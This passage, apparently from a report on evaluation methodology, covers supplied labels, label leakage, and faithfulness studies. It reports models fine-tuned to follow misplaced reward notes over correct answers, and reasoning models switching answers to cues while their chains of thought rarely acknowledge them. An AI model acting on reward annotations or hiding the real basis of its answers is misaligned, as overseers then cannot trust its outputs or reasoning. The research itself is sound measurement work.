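Ignoring the pairing wastes information. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives the formula for two separate sets of scores, SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)²), and recommends paired comparison as an easy improvement. For the 6-point difference, the unpaired formula gives a wider interval, from −8 to 20. Pairing helps because an easy exam tends to be easy in both conditions, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that researchers publish the paired differences with their standard errors. Readers usually can't calculate these from two overall percentages. For example, Llama's 4.6-point improvement on GPQA-Main with its own explanations has an unpaired margin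 of nearly 6 points either way, and the paired margin can't be calculated from the published averages.

The usual approximation gives a sample size of about 470 exams to detect a true 6-point difference 80% of the time when 22% of exams change between conditions. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language model evaluations, has a function for this kind of calculation and can also simulate the case where the same items are hard in both runs.

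Responses to the same question are not independent. RiceChem covers only four chemistry questions, so a model that misunderstands one of them may make errors on hundreds of responses. *evalci* accounts for this by resampling whole groups of related items when it estimates uncertainty, and it also treats repeated runs of a single item as a group. Resampling can't do much with only four groups, though. Results on RiceChem can be precise for those four questions, but they are only a very rough guide to chemistry questions in general.

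*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance to compare more than two sets of scores. With two sets, this gives the same test as a paired comparison. An evaluator could apply it to all four conditions, but it tests whether any of them differ, which is already clear when the scores range from 52 to 91%. Intervals for the two parts of the gain are more informative.

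### MATH in 2021, when writing the steps made things worse

One of the earliest measurements of both parts of the gain found no benefit from labels the model generated itself. MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from high school mathematics competitions, each with a full written solution. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on an equal mix of problems followed by the final answer and problems followed by the whole solution, so they could ask the same model for either.

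| Model | Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Answers directly | 6.9% |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Writes its own solution first | 5.3% |
| GPT-2, 0.7 billion parameters | Answers directly | 6.4% |
| GPT-2, 0.7 billion parameters | Reads the true solution up to the final answer | About 40% |

The larger model scored 1.6 points lower when it wrote a solution, and the smaller model scored about 34 points higher when it read one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that one wrong line causes errors in the lines after it. In the mixture above, q would have been tiny, and a model that rarely writes a correct solution has little to gain from following its own.

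The two results can't be combined in one decomposition because they come from models of different sizes. Hendrycks and colleagues also gave the smaller model partial solutions both during fine-tuning and in the test, so it had already been trained to complete them.

The 40% is surprisingly low for a model that has everything except the last line, since in many of the solutions, though not all, the answer follows immediately from the text before it. GPT-2 often had trouble converting Z into an answer, as well as finding a solution in the first place. The 34-point gain alone reveals only the trouble with finding solutions.

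By the end of that year, the effect of a model's own labels had reversed, at least on easier problems. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family on GSM8K, which contains grade school math problems that take two to eight steps. The model solved 20.6% of the problems when it wrote the solution before the answer, and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly.

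Compared with the other study, Cobbe and colleagues used a larger model and simpler problems, and a calculator filled in the arithmetic as the model wrote its steps. A model that writes no steps presumably has little use for the calculator, so some of the 15-point gain may come from the calculator. Still, the reversal fits the prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues that written solutions could start to help once models were no longer confused by their own steps. By 2026 models could depend very strongly on writing out their reasoning, as when GPT-5.6 Sol fell towards PetriBench's baseline with its reasoning mode off. The sign of A_own − A_none therefore depends on the model and the task, so old measurements don't reliably predict it for a new system.

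### ABRA, where a tool returns the outline

*ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find a nodule on a chest scan and outline it, as a radiologist might. The agents worked in real radiology software, calling tools to scroll through images and place annotations. In the real version of the task, the agent can fetch the images and has to find the nodule. In the "oracle" version, it can't fetch the images, but a simulated detector gives it the coordinates of the reference outline, and it only has to place that outline on the scan.

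In the benchmark's second pair of tasks, the agent fills in a structured report on a breast MRI, and the simulated detector returns the correct entries. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the table shows results for five of the ten models.

| Model | Outline, supplied | Outline, from images | Report, supplied | Report, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
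| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

Across all ten models, outline scores ranged from 0.69 to 1.00 with the detector and from 0.00 to 0.25 without it. Maksudov and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble seeing, not operating the software. This is convincing for the outlines, because the models ran the tools almost without error in the real version and most of the outline tasks told them which image to open. When the task named the image, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically put its outline 116 pixels from the centre of a nodule that was only about 12 pixels across.

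In the oracle version, the supplied outline is already the answer, so the "rule" is to copy it. A score of 1.00 shows that Claude can pass coordinates from one tool to another. This version corresponds to the supplied label without X, and ABRA has no condition in which an agent has both the images and the outline. The score therefore doesn't show whether Claude would notice an outline drawn around a healthy blood vessel.

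Maksudov and colleagues describe the two versions as paired, but there are 151 real outline tasks and 51 oracle ones, and the oracle set has a much smaller share of single-image tasks. The 151 tasks also come from only 22 nodules in nine patients, and each model attempted each task once. These limitations might explain a difference of 0.05 between two models, but they don't explain a gap of 0.98.

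In the reports, a ceiling on scores distorts comparisons between models. Eight of the ten models scored 1.00 with the detector, so their gain is 1 minus their score without it. Gemma 4 gained more than Claude (0.94 versus 0.36) because it was worse at reading the scans. The test is too easy for these gains to show which model makes better use of a supplied finding. Even a perfect result on 50 reports is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. The scores without the detector also need a guessing baseline, because some report entries are much more common than others and near misses earn partial credit, so an agent can score reasonably well without seeing anything in the images.

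Gemini 3 Pro consulted the detector every time and copied the supplied entries correctly in every report it submitted, but it failed to submit a report in 42% of cases. Its gain of only 0.08 on the reports therefore doesn't show that it hardly needed the detector. Kimi K2.5 always submitted a report but changed the location of the finding in 62% of them, and lost little because that entry has a small weight. When A_gold falls short of 100%, it helps to read the failures before deciding what they mean.

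### When it is fair to supply the labels

Supplying labels is a sound method when the evaluator wants to measure the later step. If a model gets its own marks right on only one exam in ten, the evaluator learns almost nothing from runs with those marks about how well the model works from correct ones, and the few usable exams will be the easy ones. Supplying correct labels makes every exam usable. Yan and colleagues used expert explanations for a similar reason, since a second stage that failed with correct explanations would have been useless for scoring models' own explanations.

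Testing with the correct labels supplied is also fair when the finished system will have labels. Suppose teaching assistants will go on filling in rubrics, and the model's job is to write feedback that explains the marks to the student. That test should include the correct marks. The feedback has to refer to what the student wrote, so the model can't write it from the marks alone.

The result then needs a name that describes what it measures, such as "score calculation from correct marks" instead of "chemistry grading", with label-free accuracy printed next to it. ABRA does this fairly well by reporting both versions of each task side by side.

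Labels used in practice will also contain mistakes. Maksudov and colleagues suggest that a specialised model could find the abnormalities while a language model manages the workflow, but they acknowledge that ABRA doesn't measure how errors would pass from one to the other. We can roughly estimate the effect of such errors for the invented grader. If the teaching assistants mark 80% of exams perfectly, and their wrong marks happen to give the right total 10% of the time, a model that works only from their marks will score about 0.8 × 91% + 0.2 × 10%, or 75%. Finding out whether a model would catch any of those mistakes requires a separate test with deliberately wrong labels.

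## Checking whether a label gives away more than it names

A rubric mark for "explains core charge" should record only whether the student explained core charge. If the mark also contains other information about the final score, a model can do well with it for the wrong reason, and a teacher who corrects the mark may get an unexpected score. This extra information is called leakage. Researchers have studied it mainly in numerical concept values and written explanations.

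### Concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor turns the input into values for a list of named concepts, and an answer predictor predicts the answer from those values alone. In a bird recognition task, the concepts might include a pointed beak and red plumage, and the answer is the species. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe three ways to train the two predictors. All three come from a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues.

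- In independent training, the answer predictor learns from the annotators' concept values, and the concept predictor learns separately.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the answer predictor then learns from its outputs.
- In joint training, both learn at once by reducing a combined loss, L = L_answer + λ L_concepts, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

Independent training resembles teacher forcing, since the answer predictor practises only on correct values and has to work from predicted ones later.

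The concept predictor outputs probabilities, such as 0.51 or 0.99. A model uses soft concepts if it passes these probabilities on unchanged, and hard concepts if it first rounds them to true or false.

### How 0.51 and 0.99 can mean different scores

In the earlier example, half of the students whose correct marks are (true, false, true, false) get 5 and half get 4, because graders sometimes deduct a point for poor presentation. A model with soft concepts could give the third mark a value of 0.99 when the answer is tidy and 0.51 when it is untidy. Both values round to true, so a teacher who reads the rounded marks sees no difference between the students. The answer predictor can still learn that 0.99 goes with a score of 5 and 0.51 with a score of 4.

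Joint training encourages this directly. A value of 0.51 for a true mark gives a higher concept loss than 0.99 does (0.67 compared with 0.01), but if λ is small, the improvement in score prediction outweighs the increase. In sequential training, the concept predictor is not rewarded for signalling the score. Its values may differ anyway, perhaps because untidy writing is harder to read, and the answer predictor can learn to use the difference. An answer predictor trained independently receives only zeros and ones during training, so it cannot learn to use the signal. It may still respond to soft values at test time, since even plain addition turns 0.99 and 0.51 into scores of 4.98 and 4.02.

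Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, measure leakage as the information that the soft values add about the answer once the hard values are known:

I(Y; soft | hard) = H(Y | hard) − H(Y | soft, hard)

For these students, the hard marks leave one bit of uncertainty about the score and the soft value leaves none, so the leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Ragkousis and Parbhoo locate leakage with decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes/no questions. The first tree uses only hard values, so it puts all these students in one group. The group has a leak if a question about a soft value, such as whether the third mark is above 0.75, separates the 5s from the 4s.

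*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the same quantity with two classifiers. One predicts the answer from the annotators' concept values, and the other also uses the model's soft values. The estimate is the difference between their average losses. On artificial data with a known source of leakage, the estimate generally fell as the leakage was reduced. It was occasionally negative, though the true quantity cannot be. An estimate near zero doesn't rule out leakage, because the classifier may have missed the pattern.

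The choice of hard values matters when a fixed rule determines the score. The annotators' marks then fully determine the score, so leakage measured against them is always zero. Leakage measured against the model's own rounded marks can be positive, but it then includes uncertainty that a probability is meant to express. For example, a model that outputs 0.51 because it is uncertain whether the student earned the third item is providing useful information about the score.

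### Does rounding remove the leak?

Lockhart and colleagues built a small dataset called BLOBS to isolate the problem. Its points lie on a plane, and each has one true/false concept and one of two classes. Knowing the concept does not help predict the class. The model got 49.5% of classes right with hard concepts and 85.6% with soft concepts. The soft value depends on how far a point lies from the line that separates true from false, and in this dataset that distance differs between the classes.

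They also repeated a 2021 experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, in which a model has to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Its only concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4", and the data contain no 3s or 4s. Accuracy should be about 50%, as it was with hard concepts, but it was 67% with soft concepts.

Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about the concept, which is sometimes informative. Lockhart and colleagues therefore ran the concept predictor many times with some of its nodes randomly switched off, rounded each result, and averaged the rounded results. Accuracy stayed at 50% on BLOBS, but on another dataset, where uncertainty about the concept does indicate the class, it rose from 52% with ordinary rounding to 95%.

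They conclude that rounding prevents leakage completely, but other papers contradict this. Makonnen and colleagues cite the 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues as showing that hard concepts leak too, though less than soft ones. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, cite the same paper for the opposite claim, that hard concepts leak significantly more.

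The survey's claim can't be right for a given trained model, because rounding can only discard information. But a model trained with hard concepts from the start is a different model, and its mistakes could leak information. If it marked the fourth item true for every tidy answer, whether or not the chemistry was right, the marks would carry information about presentation even without decimals. So "completely" is too strong as a general rule, even though rounding worked on these datasets.

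### Correcting a concept can make the answer worse

One attraction of these models is that a person can replace a wrong concept value with the true one. Researchers generally expect this to raise accuracy, but *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which corrections made some models perform worse. In the invented grader, for example, a teacher sees 0.51 for the third mark, checks the student's answer, and enters the true value, 1. The answer predictor treats a high value as a sign of tidy work, so it changes a correct score of 4 to an incorrect 5.

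Removing the leak also has a drawback. With hard marks, the model can't tell the 5s from the 4s, so it gets half of these students wrong. When the concepts don't fully determine the answer, developers therefore often allow some leakage on purpose. For example, they add a side channel, which is a set of unnamed numbers that the answer predictor sees alongside the concepts.

In June 2026 Espinosa Zarlenga argued that such leakage can be benign, meaning that the model stays accurate and corrections do no harm. According to Verghese and colleagues, he proposed two conditions. Sufficiency requires the side channel to contain any information in the input about the answer that the concepts leave out. Localisation requires the information about each named concept to stay in that concept's value and not spread into the side channel.

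Verghese and colleagues prove that these conditions don't guarantee safe corrections. A correction can do arbitrarily large harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired. The answer predictor learns to use the predicted concepts, including their usual errors, together with the side channel. Correcting a concept while the side channel stays fixed can therefore create a combination that never occurred in training.

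They define harm as a rise in the average loss:

harm(S) = loss after correcting the concepts in S − loss before any correction

The loss depends on the model's confidence as well as its answer, so harm can be positive even if no answer changes. The researchers tested for harm on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 bird images from 200 species. They chose 80 different sets of 50 concepts, trained models with a side channel on each set, and then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders.

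Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the loss by 0.0198 on average. Adding a training term for the loss after full correction brought the average change to −0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the loss still rose above its starting value at some point. A second term, which penalises any single correction that raises the loss, reduced that share to 51.4%. Corrections also tended to do more harm when the chosen concepts left more of the answer unexplained.

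The 91.2% figure sounds worse than it is, because an order counts as harmful if the loss rises even slightly at any intermediate point, and the largest rise averaged only 0.0054. The loss figures don't show how many species predictions a correction would change. Verghese and colleagues report that neither term had much effect on accuracy before correction, which stayed at about 78%. Still, a test in which every mark is correct doesn't cover the ordinary case, since a teacher will usually correct one or two marks and leave the rest.

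### Explanations that state the answer

A written explanation can leak the answer by stating it. For example, "The student explains core charge, so the score is 5" lets a reader skip adding up the marks. If the text also contains the correct marks, stating the score adds no information in the strict sense, because the marks already determine it, but it would still help a model that adds badly. Leakage in text therefore depends on what a particular reader can extract, and the main measures all train a separate model to act as the reader.

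Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call their reader a simulator. They fine-tuned T5-Base, a small language model, to predict the tested model's output from the input and the explanation. During training they randomly left out one or the other, so the simulator can also make predictions from the input alone or the explanation alone. An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator gets the output right from the explanation alone. The gain for each item is

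gain = [right with input and explanation] − [right with input alone]

where each bracket is 1 if the simulator predicts the output correctly and 0 if it doesn't. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) averages the gain separately for the two groups and gives the groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ × (mean gain of leaking explanations + mean gain of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose 80 explanations leak and have a mean gain of 0.40, while 20 don't leak and have a mean gain of 0.05. (These numbers are invented.)

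Raw mean = (80 × 0.40 + 20 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.33

LAS = (0.40 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.225

Subtracting the accuracy achieved with the input alone removes credit for outputs that were easy to guess without the explanation. Weighting the two groups equally stops the leaking majority from dominating the average, but leaking explanations still contribute 0.20 of the 0.225. Equal weighting also makes the result depend heavily on a few items. A mean gain of 0.05 over the 20 nonleaking explanations is a net gain of one item, and one more success among them would raise LAS by 0.025 but the raw mean by only 0.01. If every explanation leaks, the nonleaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

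That last problem is realistic, because good explanations often give the answer away. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of the human explanations in one dataset leak, and about 97% in another. The division into leaking and non-leaking explanations is also rough. When the researchers took the simulator's role on 600 items, they could tell the output from the explanation alone in 87 of the 214 cases that T5 had classed as non-leaking. LAS also did not correlate well with crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation alone gave away the output.

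### REV and RORA

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare an explanation with an empty one that merely joins the question and answer into a statement, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They trained two evaluators on correct answers and human explanations. One sees the empty explanation, b, and the other sees b and the real explanation, r. For an answer y,

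REV = log p(y | r, b) − log p(y | b)

If the probability of "refrigerator" rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the real explanation is added, REV is 0.47 with natural logarithms. An explanation that only repeats the question and answer should score about zero, because b already contains the same information.

REV can give a high score to an explanation for a wrong answer, and it doesn't measure factual accuracy. Chen and colleagues applied it to reasoning that two older language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, wrote before answering commonsense questions. The average scores were similar, 0.92 and 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59%. Scores also vary with the choice of evaluator and the quality of the human explanations it was trained on.

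Another weakness is that when b makes the answer obvious, a real explanation has almost nothing to add. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points this out and proposes a three-stage measure that tries to make the evaluator ignore leaking words.

1. A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Words that strongly affect its predictions are probably leaks, since it is too simple to follow the reasoning.
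2. A second model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, while the recorded answer stays the same. "The answer is True" now also appears as "The answer is False" on the same item, so the phrase no longer predicts anything.
3. An evaluator learns from all the versions, with a penalty unless the same way of predicting is best for each of them. A baseline model learns from the question alone.

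The score is the average improvement of this evaluator over the baseline:

RORA = average of [log p(y | x, r) − log p(y | x)]

Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on StrategyQA, a set of true/false questions that come with relevant facts. They also made deliberately leaky versions of the explanations. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Explanation | LAS | REV | RORA |
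|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts plus the answer | Undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined into a statement | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| The answer only | Undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

RORA is the only metric that gives the facts roughly the same score with and without the answer, and ranks both above the explanations with no facts. Its scores also correlated better with people's judgements of individual explanations (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV). However, REV ranked the leaking explanations sensibly on a second dataset, where each question has its own answer options.

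These tests favour RORA because its designers wrote the leaks and made them obvious. The simple model in the first stage might not detect a hint that takes some inference to decode. The penalty in the third stage also needs tuning, since a very strong one pushes all the scores towards zero. Like REV, RORA doesn't check whether an explanation is true.

None of the three measures suits a plain set of rubric marks. A simulator that has learned to add would predict every score from the marks alone, so all the marks would count as leaking and LAS would be undefined. REV would compare the marks with a statement that already contains the score. RORA's first stage would probably flag the marks because they predict the score. These measures are more useful for comments that annotators write next to the marks. A simpler check is to train a small classifier to predict the score from the comments with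 the marks removed. If it does much better than guessing the most common score, an evaluator should look at what the comments give away before supplying them to a model.

### Why a leaking label may still go unused

A high score on any of these measures shows that a label contains information about the answer, and that a model trained to look for this information can extract it. The model under test is a different model and may have ignored the label.

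One of Hase and colleagues' models chose its answer first and then wrote an explanation with access to that answer. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator predicted 99.97% of this model's answers from the input and explanation. The model's explanations had an LAS of 4.3 percentage points, the same as human explanations. Yet they can't have influenced its answers, which it had already chosen.

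The measures can also miss large differences in how much models rely on the text. REV and RORA use only the text and the answer it is supposed to support, so they give the same prompts the same score whichever model receives them. But when the reward note stood beside a wrong option, Jia and Wu's models that were fine-tuned with such notes almost always chose that option, while those fine-tuned without them rarely did.

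## Moving the label to a wrong value and reading the explanation

To test whether a grading model relies on a supplied label, an evaluator can put a wrong label in the prompt and see whether the score changes to match. If the model also explains its score, the evaluator can check whether the explanation gives the label as a reason.

### Three numbers from the same exams

The evaluator runs each test item at least three times and changes only the label.

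1. With no label, which gives the label-free accuracy.
2. With the correct label, which shows how well the model can use the label at all.
3. With a wrong label, which gives both the accuracy under a wrong label and the label-following rate (how often the model gives the answer that the wrong label implies).

Accuracy under a wrong label can't replace the label-following rate. Suppose a grader scores only 30 of 100 exams correctly when one mark in each rubric is wrong. The other 70 scores might all match the altered rubrics, which would mean the grader adds up whatever marks are in its prompt. They might also be scattered over other values, which would suggest the conflict between rubric and exam disrupts its scoring.

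The wrong label has to imply a different score from the correct one, and preferably also from the score the model gives unaided. If the grader already gives our student a 3 without any marks, changing the third mark to false won't show whether it uses the marks, because the altered marks also add up to 3. The evaluator can check how often the model gives the "wrong label" answer without a label. One of the models that Jia and Wu trained on notes favoured the designated wrong option on 6% of questions even without a note.

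Jia and Wu also recommend testing a comparison model trained without the labels, and counting every item in the denominator, including items with no readable answer.

### Solving a task and following a label

Label-free accuracy and the label-following rate can each be high or low independently of the other, so there are four combinations. Jia and Wu fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions with or without a "(Reward: 5)" note beside the correct option, and these models show three of the four.

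| | Rarely follows a wrong label | Usually follows a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Usually right without a label | Does its own work (commonsense questions, trained without notes) | Can do the work but defers to the label (commonsense questions, trained with notes) |
| Often wrong without a label | Can't do the task and doesn't use the label, or the test couldn't read its answers | Needs the label (mathematics problems, trained with notes) |

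When Jia and Wu gave the mathematics problems to models that had not been fine-tuned, their program could extract an answer from only 36 to 47% of the outputs. The measured accuracy of 9 to 16% is therefore poor evidence of how well those models do mathematics.

Which combination is best depends on what the label is for. A teacher who corrects a rubric mark wants the grader to follow the correction, but a school that imports marks from an unreliable source wants a grader that notices mistakes. In Jia and Wu's experiment, following is a fault because nobody would want a model to answer questions by looking for a reward note.

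The same table can also sort individual items. Suppose a grader is right on 75% of exams without labels and follows wrong labels on 25%. Those averages don't show whether it defers only on the exams it can't grade, which is fairly sensible, or abandons correct scores it could have worked out.

Jia and Wu therefore counted "paired flips", where the option with the highest score changes from the correct one to the wrong one when the misplaced note appears. Their version of Qwen3-8B favoured the correct option without the note on 233 of 294 commonsense questions (79%), and it flipped on all 233. On the other 61 questions, it did not favour the correct option even without the note, and it favoured the marked option when the note appeared.

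### What it took to create the dependence

Jia and Wu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 8,000 questions from CommonsenseQA. The models could answer most questions without a note, but they almost always followed a misplaced note, so their accuracy fell close to zero.

The annotation did not need to use the word "reward" in training. Jia and Wu trained other copies with "(Temperature: 5)" or the nonsense word "(Florp: 5)" beside the correct option, and these followed a misplaced annotation on 99 to 100% of questions. But changing the word at test time did affect how often a model followed the annotation. A Qwen3 model trained on "Reward" followed a misplaced "points" annotation on 96% of questions, "Florp" on 81%, "Temperature" on 55% and "Cost" on 23%. The order differed for other models and prompts. An evaluator who tests with a different field name from the one used in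 training could therefore badly underestimate how much the model depends on the annotation.

The note's reliability during training mattered much more. Jia and Wu varied how often the note marked the correct option, but always trained the model on the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen3 followed a misplaced note 5.3% of the time when the training notes had been right half the time, and 94.6% when they had always been right. Accuracy without a note fell only from 91% to 86%.

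On mathematics problems, most of the rise in following the notes came at reliabilities of roughly 80 to 100%, with fitted midpoints between 0.86 and 0.94. Label-free accuracy also fell as reliability rose. For Qwen3, it was 67% when the notes were right 90% of the time, 63% at 95% and 57% at 98%, and it collapsed when the notes were always right. So a training set with a few wrong labels can still produce strong dependence. Jia and Wu hypothesize that following a reliable note is easier to learn than solving the problem, but they didn't measure the difficulty of either.

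The notes don't have to be common either. When about 1% of the training examples (61 of 6,000) had a note, Gemma's accuracy with a misplaced note was about 48%. A model trained without notes scored 82%, although the two tests used different numbers of questions. When 10% of the examples had a note, Gemma's accuracy with a misplaced note was 8%.

Telling the models to ignore the note hardly helped. With the instruction in the prompt, Qwen3 answered 9 of 300 questions correctly and followed the note on the other 291, compared with 4 and 296 without it. Gemma followed the note on all 300. Jia and Wu tried only one wording here, so better prompts may exist. They also put an instruction to ignore the note in every training example, and the models still followed it more than 99% of the time. This is to be expected, because the note was still right on every training example, so ignoring it never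 gave a better answer.

The model also depended on annotations it had never trained on. Jia and Wu tested the Qwen3 model trained on "Reward" by putting other favourable-looking annotations beside wrong options.

| Annotation beside a wrong option | Share of questions on which the model chose that option |
|---|---|
| (Reward: 5) | 99.3% |
| [Score: 9/10] | 97.7% |
| (Rating: 4.8/5) | 91.3% |
| (RM score: 8.7) | 86.0% |
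| (Quality: High) | 80.0% |

These formats are also invented, and Jia and Wu didn't check how often such fields appear in real training data. In another test, they gave a Qwen3 model ordinary mathematics problems and a prompt saying it would receive "5 reward for answering 42". It answered 42 on 79.5% of the problems.

A stronger annotation could override the reward note. When one option was marked "(Correct answer)" and another had the reward note, Qwen3 chose the option with the note only 13.8% of the time. An earlier run had given 78.6%, but Jia and Wu couldn't reproduce that result and withdrew it. They point out that the 13.8% doesn't show that Qwen3 prefers the truth, because "(Correct answer)" is also an annotation.

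They also tested notes that carried no information. When the note was beside a random option, the models chose that option on 99 to 100% of questions and were right only 22 to 26% of the time. When every option had "(Reward: 5)" beside it, so that the notes favored none of them, Qwen3 got 80% right and Llama 74%. Gemma got only 37%, even though it did well without notes. Making a label uninformative is therefore a different test from removing it, and an evaluator who runs only one could misjudge what the model can do unaided.

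### When the test measures nothing

An evaluator can read a model's choice on a multiple-choice question by letting the model write an answer or by looking at the score it gives each option letter as its next word. The second method is faster and works even when the model starts with a long preamble, but it can fail without any obvious sign.

Jia and Wu used option scores to test Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B before any fine-tuning. Qwen3 favoured option A on all 300 questions, wherever the note was. Because A was the marked wrong option on 52 of them, the model's apparent label-following rate was 17.3%, the same as if it had never read the note.

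The same thing happened in an experiment with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A setting called β controls how closely the trained model stays to the original. The marked wrong option scored highest on 81% of questions at β = 0.05, on 62% at β = 0.1, and again on 17.3% at β = 0.5. The model trained at β = 0.5 also favoured A every time, so the 17.3% is only the share of questions where the marked option was A, and it isn't evidence that a higher β protects against label-following. Comparing the model's choices with and without the label exposes the problem, since a model that makes the same choice on every item in every condition can't provide evidence about the label.

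The two ways of reading answers can also give different results. Jia and Wu fine-tuned one Qwen3 model on general instructions without notes. Option A scored highest almost every time, but when the model wrote its answers, it chose the marked wrong option on 59.7% of questions, compared with 12 to 16% for models trained on commonsense questions without notes.

This complicates the explanation of the main result. Perhaps models have some tendency to follow such notes from the start, and training on questions without notes suppresses it. Training with notes would then partly preserve that tendency rather than create it. Jia and Wu acknowledge this possibility but didn't test the written answers of models without fine-tuning, which could settle it. Either way, the fine-tuned models clearly depend on the notes.

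### From an answer tag to a rubric mark

The reward note marks the answer itself, so the results apply to intermediate labels only by analogy. If a grader adds badly, its label-following rate will be low even if it relies only on the rubric. The rate should therefore be compared with the grader's accuracy under correct labels. For a grader that gets 91% right with correct labels, a label-following rate of 85% would be close to the maximum.

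In one experiment, Jia and Wu used something a little closer to an intermediate label. They trained Qwen3 with a short description, rather than a number, added to the correct option. When they moved the description to a wrong option, the model chose that option 99.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a model trained without such descriptions. But the description was still attached to one of the answers, so the model didn't have to work anything out from it.

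A rubric may also be easier to doubt. If an evaluator changes one mark out of four, the other three still agree with the student's text, and a model that reads the text could notice the contradiction. Nothing in a multiple-choice question contradicts a reward note except the correct answer itself. I would expect following rates for rubrics to be lower for this reason, but that is a guess, and the only way to find out is to run the test on rubrics. (Editing marks that the model wrote itself is a different test, because those marks are part of its own reasoning.)

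### Does the explanation mention the label?

When a model follows a label, its explanation can mention the label or give some other reason. Researchers have mostly studied this by adding a cue to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. This is similar to the moved-label test.

1. Ask the question without a cue and record the answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different option.
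3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to that option.
4. Read the chain of thought for each of these and decide whether it acknowledges the cue.

The acknowledgement rate is then

number of chains that acknowledge the cue / number of answers that switched to the cued option

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the two best-known studies. The first is the 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues mentioned earlier, which included cues such as an answer from a supposed expert. In the second, from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of cue on models trained to reason at length before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the cue tended to be longer than those that did. When further training with rewards for correct answers made models exploit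 cues more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

An acknowledgement rate can hide how often the cue had any effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) used the same procedure with several smaller models. These are the results for Gemma-3-4B on 2,376 easy science questions.

| Cue | Answers that switched to the cued option | Chains that acknowledged the cue |
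|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 1,427 (60% of questions) | 246 (17% of switches) |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 2,282 (96%) | 10 (0.4%) |
| Black squares marking the option | 69 (3%) | 0 |

The black squares have the lowest acknowledgement rate, but only 3% of answers switched when they were added. Almost any change to a prompt alters a few answers, so the squares may not have caused some of those switches. A chain of thought isn't unfaithful for omitting a cue that had no effect. A run with neutral text in place of the cue would show how many switches to expect by chance. This control matters little for the metadata cue, since nearly every answer switched.

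Most of these cues are wrong or look suspicious, whereas a benchmark's supplied labels are correct. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this pattern holds more widely, a model that works from correct rubric marks may mention them much less often than the studies of wrong cues suggest.

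### Three classifiers, three answers

With thousands of chains, researchers usually use a program to judge whether each one acknowledges the cue. In *Lie to Me*, Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions, once without a cue and once with each of six cues, or 41,832 runs in all. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), takes 10,276 cases from five of the cue types in which the answer switched to the cued option, and applies three classifiers to the same chains.

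- The first looks for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". It found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of chains.
- The second starts with the same patterns and sends any chain without a match to three language models, which vote. It found 82.6%.
- The third is Claude Sonnet 4, which judges whether the chain presents the cue as a reason for the answer. It found 69.7%.

The overall gap of 13 points hides larger ones for individual models.

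| Model | Word patterns | Patterns and vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
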